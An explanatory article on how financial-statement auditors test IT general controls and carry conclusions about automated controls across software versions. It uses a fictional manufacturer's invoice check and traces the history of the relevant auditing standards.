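# IT general controls over software changes: how auditors carry conclusions from one system version to the next

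## Automated controls, general controls and software that keeps changing

Information technology general controls (ITGCs, or general IT controls) are a company's controls over changes to its programs, access to them and their daily operation. Software now does much of the checking that keeps a company's accounts right. Auditors of financial statements test ITGCs because, after seeing an automated check work once, they need some reason to believe that it also worked at other times.

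The auditor tests software on one day but reports on a whole year or on the position at its end, and the company keeps changing the software in between. The American standard for auditing a company's internal control is *AS 2201*, issued by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of listed companies. Under *AS 2201*, an opinion on the controls themselves concerns a single date, though the auditor needs evidence that they worked for a sufficient period. An auditor who wants to rely on the controls when auditing the accounts needs evidence that they worked throughout the period of reliance.

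Averill Pumps, a fictional manufacturer, has a financial year ending on 31 December. Its purchasing system, written in-house, compares each supplier's invoice with the order and blocks payment if the invoice exceeds the order by more than 5%. On a $10,000 order, it allows an invoice for $10,500 but blocks one for $10,501. On 14 May, the auditor tests a few invoices on either side of the limit, and the check works. Averill puts 400 changes live that year. If they are spread evenly, nearly 150 come before the test and about 250 after it. The May result alone therefore doesn't prove that the check worked in February, or that it kept working after the test, so the auditor needs other evidence for both periods.

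Most of the 400 changes have nothing to do with invoices, such as a new field on a supplier form, a security patch or a new tax rate. But the auditor can't tell from the count alone which ones matter, and retesting the check after every change would be far too expensive. The auditor therefore examines how Averill makes changes and uses the findings to judge whether the check still works.

When does evidence about how a company changes its software justify a conclusion about a version that no auditor has tested, and when does that inference fail? By the same reasoning, could auditors audit an AI developer's process for updating its models instead of each model version?

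### Controls, and tests of the figures themselves

The international standard on identifying risks in an audit is ISA 315 (Revised 2019), issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). The conforming Australian standard, *Auditing Standard ASA 315 Identifying and Assessing the Risks of Material Misstatement* (2022), issued by the Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (AUASB), defines controls as policies or procedures that an entity establishes to achieve the objectives of its management or governing body. A policy states what should or should not happen, and a procedure puts the policy into action. At Averill, the policy is that nobody pays an invoice that is more than 5% above its order, and the block in the purchasing system is the procedure.

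That block is an automated control, a check that software performs without human action. The standard's term, "information processing controls" (auditors used to say application controls), is broader because it also includes manual checks that directly address risks to the completeness, accuracy and validity of information. In practice, many controls are partly automated and partly manual. The AUASB staff bulletin *ASA 315 and the Auditor's Responsibilities for General IT Controls* (2022) gives the example of a manager who reads a monthly exception report on payroll. A person does the review, but it can't be reliable unless the report is.

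Auditors like automated controls because software doesn't make mistakes from fatigue. The PCAOB generally expects an automated control to carry lower risk if the relevant general controls are effective. Benchmarking, which means relying in later years on an earlier test of an automated control that has not changed, also requires those general controls to be effective.

A substantive test checks the amounts in the accounts. Averill's auditor might pick recorded purchases, trace each to its order, delivery note and invoice, and recompute the total, or write to suppliers and ask what Averill owes them. A clean result does not prove that the invoice check works. The PCAOB requires auditors to test a control directly rather than infer its effectiveness from the absence of errors in the figures. Averill's suppliers may have billed honestly all year, so the amounts could be correct even if the check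 had been broken since January.

The live system, or production, is the system that processes real transactions, as opposed to the copies on which developers write and test. A change record, often a ticket, documents a change's request, tests and approvals. When an auditor asks how a change reached the live system, the company usually shows the change record first.

### The families of general controls

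The AUASB text of ISA 315 defines general IT controls as controls over a company's IT processes that "support the continued proper operation of the IT environment", including the continued working of information processing controls and the integrity of the information in the system. The IT environment includes the purchasing program a clerk sees on the screen, the network, operating systems and databases underneath it, the staff, and the processes for managing access, changes and operations.

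The usual families of general controls follow those three processes, though some lists add program development as a fourth. The standard's own appendix, which Australia publishes as the AUASB's *Considerations for Understanding General IT Controls*, puts both development and the conversion of data from an old system to a new one under changes. The number of families matters little, because a weakness in any of them can undo Averill's invoice check in its own way.

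The most obvious risk is a program change. Suppose a developer rewrites the routine that handles foreign-currency invoices and accidentally changes the limit from 0.05 to 0.5. From that release on, the system pays an invoice for $14,900 against an order for $10,000. The AUASB appendix lists two controls against such errors: the company tests and approves application changes before moving them into production, and it restricts who can put changes live, keeping that ability separate from development. The second is an example of segregation of duties, which means dividing tasks so that the person who writes a change cannot also approve and release it. The appendix applies the same testing and approval to databases and system software, where a change can affect the check even if nobody edits the purchasing program.

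Access problems are harder to spot because the program may never change. A clerk with administrator rights could set the limit to 100% for an afternoon, pay a friend's invoice and set it back. Or a database administrator could bypass the application and raise the recorded order from $10,000 to $15,000, so that the check works as designed but matches an inflated invoice to false data. An auditor who compared the program code in January and December would find no difference. The usual controls are approval of new access rights, prompt removal of leavers' accounts, periodic review of who can do what, and tight limits on privileged accounts and on direct access to data.

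IT operations can fail without anyone doing anything wrong. Suppose an overnight job copies revised orders into the purchasing system, and it fails one night in October. A buyer has just cut an order from $10,000 to $6,000, but the system still holds the old figure, so an invoice for $9,800 passes the check. A company guards against this by restricting who may schedule such jobs, monitoring whether they finish and correcting the errors when they don't. The appendix also lists backups and intrusion detection as operations controls.

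As an example of development, suppose Averill replaces its purchasing system and moves 3,000 open orders to the new one. If the conversion duplicates some orders or drops the currency from others, the new check will compare invoices with incorrect data from the start. The control is management's approval of the conversion after balancing and reconciling the old data with the new.

Strong controls in one family don't make up for a gap in another. In an example from the AUASB bulletin, an auditor finds that an automated three-way match (order, shipping document, invoice) is effective, and so is the general control that stops privileged users from making unauthorized changes to it. But no control protects the database that stores the usernames and passwords of the people authorized to change the match. Anyone who got into that database could pose as one of them, so the auditor may be unable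 to rely on either result. The bulletin's solution is to check the system's logs to see whether anyone changed how the match operated. The board's staff wrote the example as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such gaps occur.

For simple commercial software, the AUASB appendix marks the controls over application changes as not applicable. The auditor would just verify that the company has no source code installed, since the company could not easily change the program without it. This exception doesn't apply to Averill, because it writes its own system.

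### Direct and indirect controls

None of these general controls involves checking an invoice. ISCA's *SSA 315 (Revised 2021) Identifying and Assessing the Risks of Material Misstatement* (2021), the Singapore text of ISA 315, distinguishes direct controls, which are "precise enough to address risks of material misstatement at the assertion level", from indirect controls, which support direct ones. An assertion is a claim implicit in the accounts, for instance that the purchases Averill recorded took place and that it recorded them at the right amounts. A misstatement is material when its size or nature would matter to people who use the accounts.

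General controls are usually indirect. The AUASB bulletin uses access as an example. A login control keeps unauthorized people out of the application, but it does not prevent or detect mistakes by authorized users. The matching control should catch those mistakes. General controls are useful to an auditor only because automated controls and system reports depend on them; they do not themselves correct figures in the accounts.

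A failed general control does not by itself make the accounts wrong. If Averill's developers can release changes without approval, the company overpays only if one of those changes damages the check, an inflated invoice then arrives, and nobody notices later in the process. Good general controls also preserve any faults in the software they protect. If Averill's programmers had built the check to compare each invoice with the wrong order, strict approval and tight access would keep it doing so all year. General controls can carry a conclusion from one version of the software to the next, but somebody must first reach that conclusion by testing the check itself.

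Reports depend on general controls in the same way. Suppose Averill's purchasing manager reviews a monthly list of blocked invoices and decides which to release. If a change to the report's logic drops one group of suppliers, she will miss their invoices however carefully she reviews the list. The AUASB bulletin warns that where general controls fail, and neither another control nor a suitable substantive procedure compensates, the auditor may be unable to rely on the automated controls in the affected application, the reports it produces or the manual reviews that use those reports.

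General controls matter only through what depends on them, so ISA 315 has the auditor work back to them from the controls they support. Under paragraph 26, as the ISCA text gives it, the auditor first identifies the controls that address risks of material misstatement, then the applications and other parts of the IT environment on which those controls run, then what could go wrong there and which general controls address it. Lastly, the auditor evaluates whether each of these controls is well designed and in place. At Averill, the auditor starts with the invoice check, then identifies the purchasing application and its database, the risk of unauthorized edits to the limit or the orders, and the release approvals and database permissions that address that risk. These steps do not lead to the controls over Averill's marketing website. An auditor who plans to rely on the invoice check must also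 test whether the general controls behind it operated effectively.

Auditors call it a deficiency when a control is missing, badly designed or not working as designed. The most severe kind is a material weakness, which the PCAOB standard defines as a deficiency, or a combination of them, that creates a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement will not be prevented or detected. Severity depends on how likely the company's controls are to miss an error, how large the error could be, and whether another control is precise enough to catch it. For example, a manager's monthly comparison of total spending with the budget helps only if it is fine enough to expose a material error. Severity does not depend on whether an error has occurred, so Averill's auditor could identify a material weakness without finding an overpaid invoice.

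### How much of the opinion rests on controls

At present, auditors cannot replace all substantive procedures with tests of controls. The PCAOB requires substantive procedures for all relevant assertions, however low the assessed risk. The international rule is similar but may soon loosen. On 5 August 2026, the IAASB (2026) opened a consultation on revisions to three standards, including ISA 330, which governs how auditors respond to the risks they have identified. According to the AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), the draft would drop the requirement to perform substantive procedures on every material class of transactions, balance and disclosure regardless of the assessed risk.

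Under the draft, tests of controls alone could suffice for a risk, but only if the risk before any controls is not near the top of the scale, the auditor has not classed it as significant, and the controls reduce it to an acceptably low level. The draft also clarifies that an indirect control may fail without changing the auditor's conclusion about the direct controls it supports. Comments are due by 15 December 2026, and the IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) schedules the final standards for the last quarter of 2027. Even if the draft is adopted unchanged, the concession would apply to each risk separately, and general controls would still need a direct control to support.

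Testing controls, then, mostly reduces the auditor's substantive work. Under paragraph 34 of ISA 315, in the ISCA text, an auditor who does not plan to test whether controls operate effectively must assess the risk of misstatement as if they gave no protection. Averill's auditor could skip those tests and examine many more purchases instead. However, paragraph 33 requires the auditor to determine whether there are risks for which substantive procedures alone cannot supply enough evidence. For those risks, the auditor has to test the controls.

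A substantive test can also depend on the software. To check what Averill owes at year-end, the auditor will probably start with a list of unpaid invoices printed by the purchasing system. The AUASB bulletin notes that an auditor can sometimes test the completeness and accuracy of such a report directly, but that some systems are too complex for this. The auditor then has to test the controls over the report, including the general controls that stop anyone from altering its logic or the data that feed it.

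## How auditors came to test general controls

Auditors once tried to audit without examining the computer. EDP Analyzer's *The Importance of EDP Audit and Control* (1977), a newsletter issue on electronic data processing (EDP, the period's term for business computing), complained that internal auditors too often "audit around" the computer, checking some of its output but ignoring the controls inside the programs. Outside auditors, who are not employees of the company they examine, were tempted to do the same.

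Auditing around the computer became harder as paper disappeared. A clerk who compares an invoice with its order can initial the invoice, and an auditor can look for the initials months later. *Management, Control and Audit of Advanced EDP Systems* (1977), a guideline from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, said that a programmed check often leaves no visible evidence that it ran, and that people can alter computer records without leaving a trace. It suggested that auditors run their own program over a year's sales to look for any that broke the company's credit policy. But it warned that without controls over access, the records might be weak evidence. Auditors who wanted to use the records therefore had to find out who could change them.

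### SAS 3 and the computer department

The AICPA wrote the auditing standards for American companies, though the PCAOB later took over those for listed companies. Its standard on computers was *Effects of EDP on the auditor's study and evaluation of internal control* (1974), usually called SAS 3. The existing standards limited the auditor's study to accounting controls, which protect assets and keep financial records reliable, and left out administrative controls such as those over efficiency. Payroll can go wrong if programmers ignore a rule about who may change a program, even though the rule looks administrative.

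SAS 3 divided the accounting controls in a computer system into general controls, which relate to all the computer department's work, and application controls, which relate to one task such as payroll. From the start, general controls included the testing and approval of programs and changes to them, as well as the organization of the department, controls built into the hardware, and controls over access to equipment and files.

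The accounting firm Touche Ross had already made a similar distinction in *Computer Controls and Audit* (1972), which separated standards for an application from standards for an installation, meaning the computer site as a whole. SAS 3 made the distinction part of the professional standards. In 1976 the AICPA circulated a draft guide with typical tests and a discussion of how a weakness might affect the rest of the audit.

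Grouping general controls by department made sense when a company had one large computer in one room, and it suited a checklist. The US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal agencies for Congress, published a guide with questionnaires for this work. Auditors using the guide first gathered background on the agency, the department and the application. They then reviewed top management's controls, the general controls over data processing, and finally the controls over the application. Averill's auditor today works in almost the reverse order.

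### What companies actually did

SAS 3 gave auditors categories of controls but did not identify which controls companies had. William Perry became research director of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) in mid-1974, and members of two of its committees told him they doubted auditors were examining computer systems properly. The study that followed, *Systems Auditability and Control*, cost more than the IIA could pay, so IBM contributed $500,000. Stanford Research Institute did the work, and IBM asked it to include users of every major brand of computer.

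According to EDP Analyzer, the researchers sent questionnaires to 500 American organizations that spent at least $22,000 a month renting data processing equipment, and 283 replied. They also wrote to government agencies and foreign companies, and visited 45 organizations in the United States, Canada, Europe and Japan. The reports, published in 1977, describe more than 200 controls within applications, 52 in computer centers and 39 over systems development. The development controls fall into seven groups, one of which is program change control.

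The catalogue gave system designers controls to copy, but it's weak evidence that those controls worked. The researchers chose which organizations to visit partly by the techniques those organizations reported, so the visits don't show what an ordinary company did. Almost none of the organizations they contacted had compared the cost of their controls with the losses the controls prevented. The surveys also found that executives, computer managers and auditors all worried about errors and poor controls but did not agree on who should oversee the controls, a problem no catalogue could fix.

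The newsletter also recounted GAO's reviews of federal systems, which show the limits of general controls. One Veterans Administration system, which made monthly payments to about 185,000 veterans in training programs, accepted incomplete entries and filled the gaps with standard values, leading to overpayments of around $700,000. The fault lay in the program's design and required no tampering. In 30 of 32 cases of faulty automated decisions, the programs used incomplete, unsuitable or wrong criteria, and strict control over later changes would have left those criteria in place.

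In its standards, GAO wanted auditors to help review the design of new systems and of "significant modifications" to existing ones, though it conceded that this might not always be feasible. If that had become normal practice, auditors would have examined each large change directly. Relying on general controls is cheaper because auditors examine how the company makes changes and a selection of the results.

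### SAS 48 and the end of a separate computer standard

By 1983 the AICPA's standards board no longer wanted a separate standard for computers. In its *Proposed statement on auditing standards* (1983), the board argued that auditors consider a client's data processing at the same time as other factors that affect an audit, and in essentially the same way. It also wanted to remove inconsistent language in SAS 3. The board made clear in the draft that the minimum study of internal control was the same whether a company kept its accounts by computer or by hand.

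The final standard, AICPA's *Effects of computer processing on the examination of financial statements* (1984), or SAS 48, replaced SAS 3 with amendments to the ordinary standards. When planning an audit, auditors now had to consider how the company processed its significant accounting information and whether they needed someone with specialized computer skills. If they used a specialist, they had to know enough to tell the specialist what to find out and to judge whether the work had done so.

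Suppose Averill's auditor plans to test purchases. Under SAS 48, the plan should cover how the purchasing system handles invoices from the beginning. A computer specialist's separate report on the data center, delivered after the plan is complete, would come too late to shape it. Audit teams may not have changed their habits when the rules changed, since a firm could keep using its old questionnaire under the new standard.

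The AICPA addressed computers again in its 2001 auditing standard *Effect of information technology on the auditor's consideration of internal control*, known as SAS 94. By then, according to the Journal of Accountancy, nearly all companies relied on IT to some extent for their reporting, operations or compliance. SAS 94 amended an existing standard on internal control, and the combined text survives as the PCAOB's *AU Section 319*.

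That text sets out the inference that Averill's auditor relies on. A programmed control should work consistently unless someone changes the program or the tables and files it uses. Once auditors have established that it works, they should therefore consider testing whether it continues to work. They might check that program changes go through the company's change controls, that the company processes transactions with the authorized version, and that other relevant general controls are effective. The inference depends on all of these conditions, because operators could run an old copy of the program even if every change was properly approved.

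### COBIT and the internal auditors' guides

The auditing standards left much of the detail open. A company that wanted to know what good change control should achieve could turn to COBIT (Control Objectives for Information and Related Technology), a catalogue of objectives for managing and controlling IT. The research foundation of ISACA, the IT auditors' association, first issued it in 1996. Each objective describes a result, such as authorizing changes before anyone makes them, and the company chooses the controls to achieve it. A small firm might use a signed form, while a bank might use an automated workflow.

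The current edition, COBIT 2019, has one objective for managing IT changes and another for accepting them and moving them into use. The first covers assessing, prioritizing and authorizing requests, handling emergencies, and tracking changes to completion. The second covers acceptance tests, data conversion, release to the live system and a review afterwards. Averill, for example, could properly authorize the rewrite of its foreign-currency routine and still release a program that allows invoices 50% above the order. Approving the request shows only that Averill wanted the change, so somebody also has to test the finished program, including the invoice limit that the rewrite was not meant to change, and accept the result.

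Many COBIT objectives concern value for money or service to users, so an auditor of financial statements has to pick out those that affect the figures. COBIT is not an auditing standard, and auditors can't conclude that a company's accounts are wrong just because the company misses a COBIT objective.

Internal auditors have a broader interest in IT. The IIA began its Global Technology Audit Guides (GTAG) in 2005 with *Information Technology Controls*. In the introduction, the IIA's president, David Richards, wrote that he had seen a need for guidance written for executives. The guide kept the division between general and application controls and listed change management as a general control. The second guide covered changes and software patches.

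The third edition of The IIA's change guide, *IT Change Management*, covers changes to servers, routers, databases and mobile devices as well as application code. Its topics include the movement of changes between environments, emergency changes, patches and performance measures, and it includes a process description and a sample audit program. According to the guide, most organizations have a change process, and the questions are how well it works and whether people follow it for all changes. The guide treats vendors' patches as ordinary changes, though many vendors now install them without the customer asking.

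An internal auditor would see an update that takes Averill's ordering website down for a day as a serious failure of change management, but Averill's external auditor may have little reason to care if the accounts correctly reflect the lost sales. The IIA's guide is useful for finding controls, but the risks it lists, which include outages and the loss of frustrated IT staff, extend well beyond the risk of misstated accounts.

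The IIA covers changes during design and development in other guidance, including those made under Agile methods and DevOps, in which development and operations teams work closely together and often release small changes. It also leaves out a detailed discussion of configuration management. If a developer at Averill submits new code and an automated pipeline tests it and puts it live ten minutes later, much of the change control happens in the development tools. An auditor would need guidance on changes both during and after development to follow that code.

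### When the law required an audit of controls

Before 2004, an American auditor who distrusted a company's controls could often do more substantive testing instead. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after Enron and other companies collapsed, changed this for many listed companies. Section 404 required management to assess the company's internal control over financial reporting, and the external auditor to report on it too.

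The PCAOB's Auditing Standard No. 2 required auditors for the first time to conduct two audits of their listed clients, the familiar audit of the accounts and a new audit of internal control (Ramos and West, 2004, *The Auditor's Guide to Understanding PCAOB Auditing Standard No. 2*). More substantive testing could still support an opinion on the accounts, but it could not replace tests of controls in the audit of internal control. Because the opinion on internal control applied at year-end, auditors also relied on general controls to extend the results of earlier tests of automated controls to that date.

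The standard also put pressure on companies. In *PCAOB Auditing Standard No. 2*, a companion guide for financial managers, Ramos and West (2004) advised that auditors would assess the quality of management's assessment, and that inadequate documentation counted as a control deficiency. Companies now had a strong reason to document and test more controls than they needed.

The IT Governance Institute, which by then published COBIT, offered further help with another list, a set of IT control objectives for Sarbanes-Oxley. The appendix of objectives has about 21 pages on general controls (program development and change, computer operations, and access) and about 6 on application controls. Page counts don't show how auditors spent their time, but a company that worked through the appendix in order would have reached the general controls long before application controls such as a check on an invoice.

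After complaints about the cost, the PCAOB replaced Auditing Standard No. 2 with Auditing Standard No. 5 in 2007. Auditors had to start with the financial statements, identify the accounts and assertions where a material misstatement could arise, and select the controls that address those risks. The PCAOB also dropped the separate evaluation of management's assessment process and included guidance on benchmarking. The IIA's GAIT method, from the same year, applied similar reasoning to choosing general controls. When the PCAOB later reorganized its standards, No. 5 became AS 2201 and kept the risk-based approach.

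### Risks first, then the controls that answer them

ISA 315 (Revised 2019) made the order of work for general controls explicit. The previous version required auditors to understand how a company responded to risks arising from IT, but didn't set out the steps. Under the revised standard, Averill's auditor moves from the invoice check to the IT risks and only then to the general controls. The AICPA adopted the same sequence in SAS 145, issued in 2021 for American audits outside the PCAOB's rules and effective for periods ending on or after 15 December 2023.

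Automated controls still depend on general controls after all these revisions. PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 12* requires auditors to understand the general controls "that are important to the effective operation of the automated controls", and GAO's 2009 manual for auditing federal information systems, *FISCAM*, still divided controls into general and application controls. Auditors now use that dependence to decide which general controls to examine. The 1977 study listed user billing, the way a computer center charges other departments, among its computer-center controls. When testing the invoice check, Averill's auditor can ignore such charges but has to consider the permission to edit orders directly in the database.

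Selecting controls by risk saves work but depends heavily on the auditor's understanding of the system. A 1970s questionnaire would have wasted some of the auditor's time on billing, but it would probably have included a question about who could alter the data files. If Averill's auditor doesn't realize that the invoice check reads its orders from a separate database, the risk-based method gives them no reason to test access to that database.

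## Carrying a past test forward: the benchmarking strategy

Benchmarking lets an auditor rely on an earlier year's test of an automated control. Suppose Averill's auditor tested the invoice check on 14 May of one year and is now auditing the next. The auditor can skip the test invoices only after showing that the old result still applies to the software Averill runs now. The PCAOB sets out how to do this in paragraphs B28 to B33 of *AS 2201*.

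The reasoning behind those paragraphs has five premises:

1. The control worked at the baseline, when the auditor last tested it directly.
2. Software does the same thing until something changes it.
3. The auditor knows about every change since the baseline.
4. None of those changes altered the control.
5. The data, parameters and operations that the control depends on remain sound.

Therefore, the control still works.

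The PCAOB doesn't present the argument in this form, but each premise matches something in the six paragraphs.

### What supports each premise

The strategy in paragraph B29 starts with a baseline, and any gap in that first test carries over into every later year. Elsewhere in the standard, the PCAOB ranks tests by how much evidence they ordinarily produce, from least to most: asking staff, observing them, inspecting documents and performing the control again. Averill's auditor used the strongest kind by putting invoices through the check. But if all of those invoices were in dollars and a separate routine handles euros, the auditor has no baseline for euro invoices.

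According to paragraph B28, entirely automated controls don't generally break down through human failure. The same premise appears in AUASB's *Auditing Standard ASA 330* (2021), the Australian text of ISA 330. The word "entirely" in B28 excludes the purchasing manager's monthly review of blocked invoices, because her judgment can vary even if the software stays the same.

Standard setters have begun to ask whether this premise holds for newer technology. The draft revision of ISA 330 includes guidance on how emerging technologies might affect the consistency of automated controls, and AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) asks Australian auditors whether they support it. Averill's check is an easy case because it compares two numbers. If a tool could give different answers about the same invoice on different days, the auditor could conclude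 much less from one test in May.

B29 sets two conditions for the premises about changes. First, general controls over program changes, access to programs and computer operations must be effective, and the auditor must continue to test them. Second, even when those general controls are good, the auditor must verify that this particular control has not changed since the baseline. The PCAOB lets the evidence for this vary with the strength of the company's change controls.

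The auditor needs to both compare the program versions and test the controls over changes and access, because each covers a gap in the other. Comparing the program in May with the program in December would miss a change that someone made in July and reversed in August, but effective controls make such a change less likely. A sample of properly approved changes doesn't show whether an unsampled change rewrote the invoice check.

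The last premise comes from B29's condition on computer operations and from B30, where the PCAOB gives the example of a program that calculates interest income from a table of rates. Even if the program still multiplies correctly, it will overstate the interest tenfold if someone enters 50% in the table instead of 5%. Averill's check likewise depends on the recorded orders, the 5% limit and the overnight job that brings in revised orders.

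### A changed control needs a new test

Benchmarking under B29 covers only new versions of a system that leave the control unchanged. Once a change alters the control, the old test no longer supports a conclusion about the control in the new version, even if the company requested, tested, approved and documented the change perfectly.

Among Averill's 400 changes in a year, one that adds a field to the supplier form probably doesn't affect the invoice check. But suppose a developer changes the check's comparison from "more than 5% above the order" to "5% or more above the order". An invoice for exactly $10,500 against a $10,000 order, which passed in May, would now fail. This small change may be an improvement, but the auditor has never tested this version of the control.

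Similarly, ISA 330 requires the auditor to test a control in the current audit if a change has affected the relevance of evidence from a previous one. The AUASB text explains that a system change that lets the company receive a new report probably doesn't affect the relevance of the old evidence, but a change in how the system accumulates or calculates data does.

The auditor therefore has to understand what each change does. A ticket titled "minor fix to purchasing" could belong in either group.

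### The invoice check over two years

On 14 May of the first year, the auditor confirms that an invoice for $10,500 passes and one for $10,501 does not. To have something to compare with later, the auditor also records what was running that day: the name of the program that contains the check, the date Averill compiled it (converted the programmers' source code into a form the computer can run), a copy of the source code, and the 5% limit, which Averill keeps in a settings table.

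The compilation date is 9 November of the previous year, and the release log shows the program went live that week. The version the auditor tested in May was therefore already running in February. As long as the settings and data were also sound, the May test helps cover the months before it as well as those after.

By 31 December, about 250 more changes have gone live. Under PCAOB standards, auditors cover this gap with roll-forward procedures, which update an interim test to the year-end, while benchmarking is a strategy for later years' audits. How much more evidence the auditor needs depends on the risk and nature of the control, the results so far, the length of the remaining period and the chance of significant changes. If the risk is low, asking staff may be enough. Averill's auditor also checks the live program, which still has its November date, and the history of the settings table,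 which has no new entries for the limit.

In August of the second year, a developer rewords the message that clerks see when the system blocks an invoice. The message is in the same program as the check, so the program's compilation date changes to 20 August. The check may be unchanged, but the auditor can no longer use the date to confirm that.

The auditor compares the source code from the baseline with the current code and finds two lines that differ, both containing the text of the message. This comparison is better evidence than the change record because it doesn't depend on the developer's description of the work. It would also reveal any unrecorded change that remains in that code. But a developer could file one version of the source code and compile another. To deal with this, Averill could compile the filed code again and compare the result with the live program, or the auditor could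 rely on Averill's controls over how it builds and releases programs.

The auditor next examines the configuration history, which logs each change to a setting with the old value, the new value, the time and the user. Seeing 5% in both May and December isn't enough, because a clerk could have raised the limit for an afternoon and then restored it. The history would contain both changes, but it is useful only if the clerk couldn't alter it. In a similar example in the AUASB text, the auditor inspects system logs to find out whether people with unauthorized access used it, and those people cannot modify the logs.

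The auditor also retests the general controls and considers whether the orders and the overnight job remain reliable. If nothing has gone wrong, the auditor can conclude that the invoice check still works and does not need to put another invoice through it.

Benchmarking may not save time for a control this simple, because testing two invoices could take less time than comparing the code. It saves more when the direct test is slow, as with an interest calculation that covers dozens of products, or when a company has hundreds of automated controls in one stable system.

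Consultants recommend much the same routine for companies that run SAP's business software. Toshkoff and Sacramone, in *Develop an Effective SAP Automated Controls Benchmarking Strategy*, use a match between orders, receipts and invoices as their example. In the first year, the company documents the configured tolerances and runs one transaction that should pass and one that should fail. For the next two years, they consider it enough to confirm that the tolerances have not changed, provided that the main general controls work. That seems too little if the company has customized the matching program or if staff can edit orders directly in the database, because the control could then stop working while the tolerances stayed the same.

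### Why the number of changes matters

A small risk from each change can add up. Suppose each change that could affect the invoice check has a 0.1% chance of silently breaking it, independent of the other changes. The chance that the check still works after *n* such changes is then 0.999ⁿ.

The chance is 99.5% after 5 changes but only 67% after 400. The table also shows the chances if better testing reduces the risk from each change to 0.01%. The last row covers the 650 changes between Averill's baseline and the end of the second year, on the pessimistic assumption that all of them could affect the check.

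| Relevant changes since the baseline | Check still works if each change carries a 0.1% risk | Check still works if each change carries a 0.01% risk |
|---|---:|---:|
| 5 | 99.5% | 99.95% |
| 50 | 95.1% | 99.5% |
| 400 | 67.0% | 96.1% |
| 650 | 52.2% | 93.7% |

The 0.1% figure is invented to show how the risk compounds. Independence is also an assumption, probably a false one, because mistakes often cluster. One developer may misunderstand the check and damage it in several releases, while the other releases are harmless. With the same average risk per change, clustering makes the check more likely to have survived. If all 400 changes were harmless together or harmful together, the chance of survival would be 99.9% rather than 67%. The calculation also ignores later repairs, and it applies only before the auditor tries to verify that the control has not changed.

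Even so, the arithmetic explains why the PCAOB tells auditors, in B31, to assess three factors when deciding whether a control suits benchmarking. One is whether the auditor can match the control to a defined program within the application. If the invoice check sits in its own small program, perhaps 5 of the 400 changes could affect it. If its logic is spread across the purchasing system, the auditor may have to treat far more of the changes as relevant.

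Another factor is the stability of the application, since each change could break the control. The PCAOB also asks whether a reliable report of the programs' compilation dates is available. If developers cannot edit the report, the auditor can often use it to establish that a program has not changed, without assessing hundreds of unrelated changes one by one.

Purchased software can be an especially good candidate for benchmarking when the chance of program changes is remote, for instance because the vendor doesn't let customers see or modify the source code (PCAOB, B32). If Averill bought such a system, its staff could still change the limit or enter a wrong order, and the vendor could still send an update.

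Strong general controls reduce the risk from each change, and fewer changes matter when the program is stable and separate from other programs. Averill could have an excellent approval process and still be a poor candidate for benchmarking if it rewrites its purchasing system every month.

### When to set a new baseline

Under B33, the auditor must eventually establish a new baseline by testing the control directly again. The PCAOB sets no fixed interval. To decide when to retest, the auditor considers how effective the IT controls are, what changes Averill has made to the specific programs that contain the control, what other related tests have covered and when, and what the consequences of an error would be. If the invoice check protects most of Averill's spending, the auditor has reason to retest it sooner than a check on office supplies.

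The auditor must also consider changes in the business, which can undermine a control even if the software stays the same. The PCAOB's example is a control designed to assume that a file contains only positive amounts. If the company starts posting negative amounts (credits) to the account, the control is no longer effective.

Suppose Averill's check adds up everything billed against an order and blocks payment when the total exceeds the order amount by more than 5%. This works while suppliers send only invoices. Averill then starts recording credits for returned goods in the same file. A $4,000 credit is already on a $10,000 order when the supplier sends an invoice for $14,000 instead of the correct $10,000. The total after the credit is $10,000, so the check doesn't block payment, and Averill overpays by $4,000.

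The premise about data fails here, because it has to mean that the transactions are still of the kind the control was built and tested to handle. The code comparison, compilation date and configuration history would not reveal this, and no entry in the file is corrupt. The auditor therefore has to ask what Averill now does differently, as well as check for software changes.

Paragraph 14 of the AUASB text of ISA 330 requires the auditor to test an unchanged control at least once in every third audit. Averill's auditor could test the invoice check in the first year, rely on that test in the second and third, and test the check again in the fourth. The auditor must also test some controls in every audit, rather than testing all of them in one year and none in the next two. With nine unchanged controls, for example, the auditor might test three each year.

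Three years is the maximum. The period can be shorter if, for example, general controls are deficient, the risk of misstatement is higher, the auditor relies more on the control, or a business change calls for a change in the control. If the control addresses a significant risk, the standard's term for a risk near the top of the scale, the auditor must test it in the current period. An auditor who classes fraudulent supplier invoices as a significant risk, and relies on the invoice check to address it, must therefore test the check every year.

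Unlike benchmarking under *AS 2201*, the ISA 330 rule also applies to manual controls, though a large manual element is a reason to retest sooner. ISA 330 requires the auditor to check for changes by combining questions with observation or inspection, such as reading a change log, so a manager's word that nothing has changed is not enough.

Auditors should apply the three-year limit only to the tested control, not to the general controls that support it. The AUASB bulletin advises auditors to test general controls every year if they rely on them, and B29 requires auditors to continue testing them. In Averill's second year, the auditor could therefore omit the test invoices but would still examine the controls over changes, access and operations.

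Some companies that follow *AS 2201* use three years anyway. Toshkoff and Sacramone call that interval generally appropriate, though they acknowledge that the PCAOB doesn't specify one. They recommend a new baseline after significant configuration changes and say that companies typically cannot benchmark controls in high-risk areas such as revenue. B28 to B33 don't prohibit this, but B33 lists the consequences of an error as a factor, so an auditor might reach the same result.

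A fixed cycle is also predictable. A dishonest employee who knows that nobody will test Averill's invoice check again until the fourth year can choose the safest time to tamper with it. The PCAOB requires auditors to vary their testing from year to year, partly to make it unpredictable. Averill's auditor might therefore set a new baseline in the second year even if all the evidence suggests that the check has not changed.

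The interval under ISA 330 could change. The draft revision would clarify when auditors may use evidence from a previous period, but the current rule applies until a revised standard takes effect.

### Shared code, changed settings and editable reports

Shared code makes it harder to tell whether a change has altered the control. Suppose Averill's purchasing program and expenses system both use the same routine in a shared library to convert foreign currency into dollars. A developer on the expenses team changes the routine to use the average rate for the month instead of the day's rate, tests it on expense claims, gets approval and puts it live. A supplier's invoice in euros, worth $10,700 at the day's rate, now converts to $10,400 and passes against a $10,000 order.

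If the purchasing program loads the routine each time it runs, changing the routine leaves the program's source code and compilation date the same. The change is also on record, so the auditor knows about it. The premise that no known change altered the control fails because the auditor defined the control as one program and left out the code it calls. Listing the shared routines at the baseline and comparing them each year would help. If there are too many to follow, it's simpler to test the invoice check again, this time with a foreign invoice.

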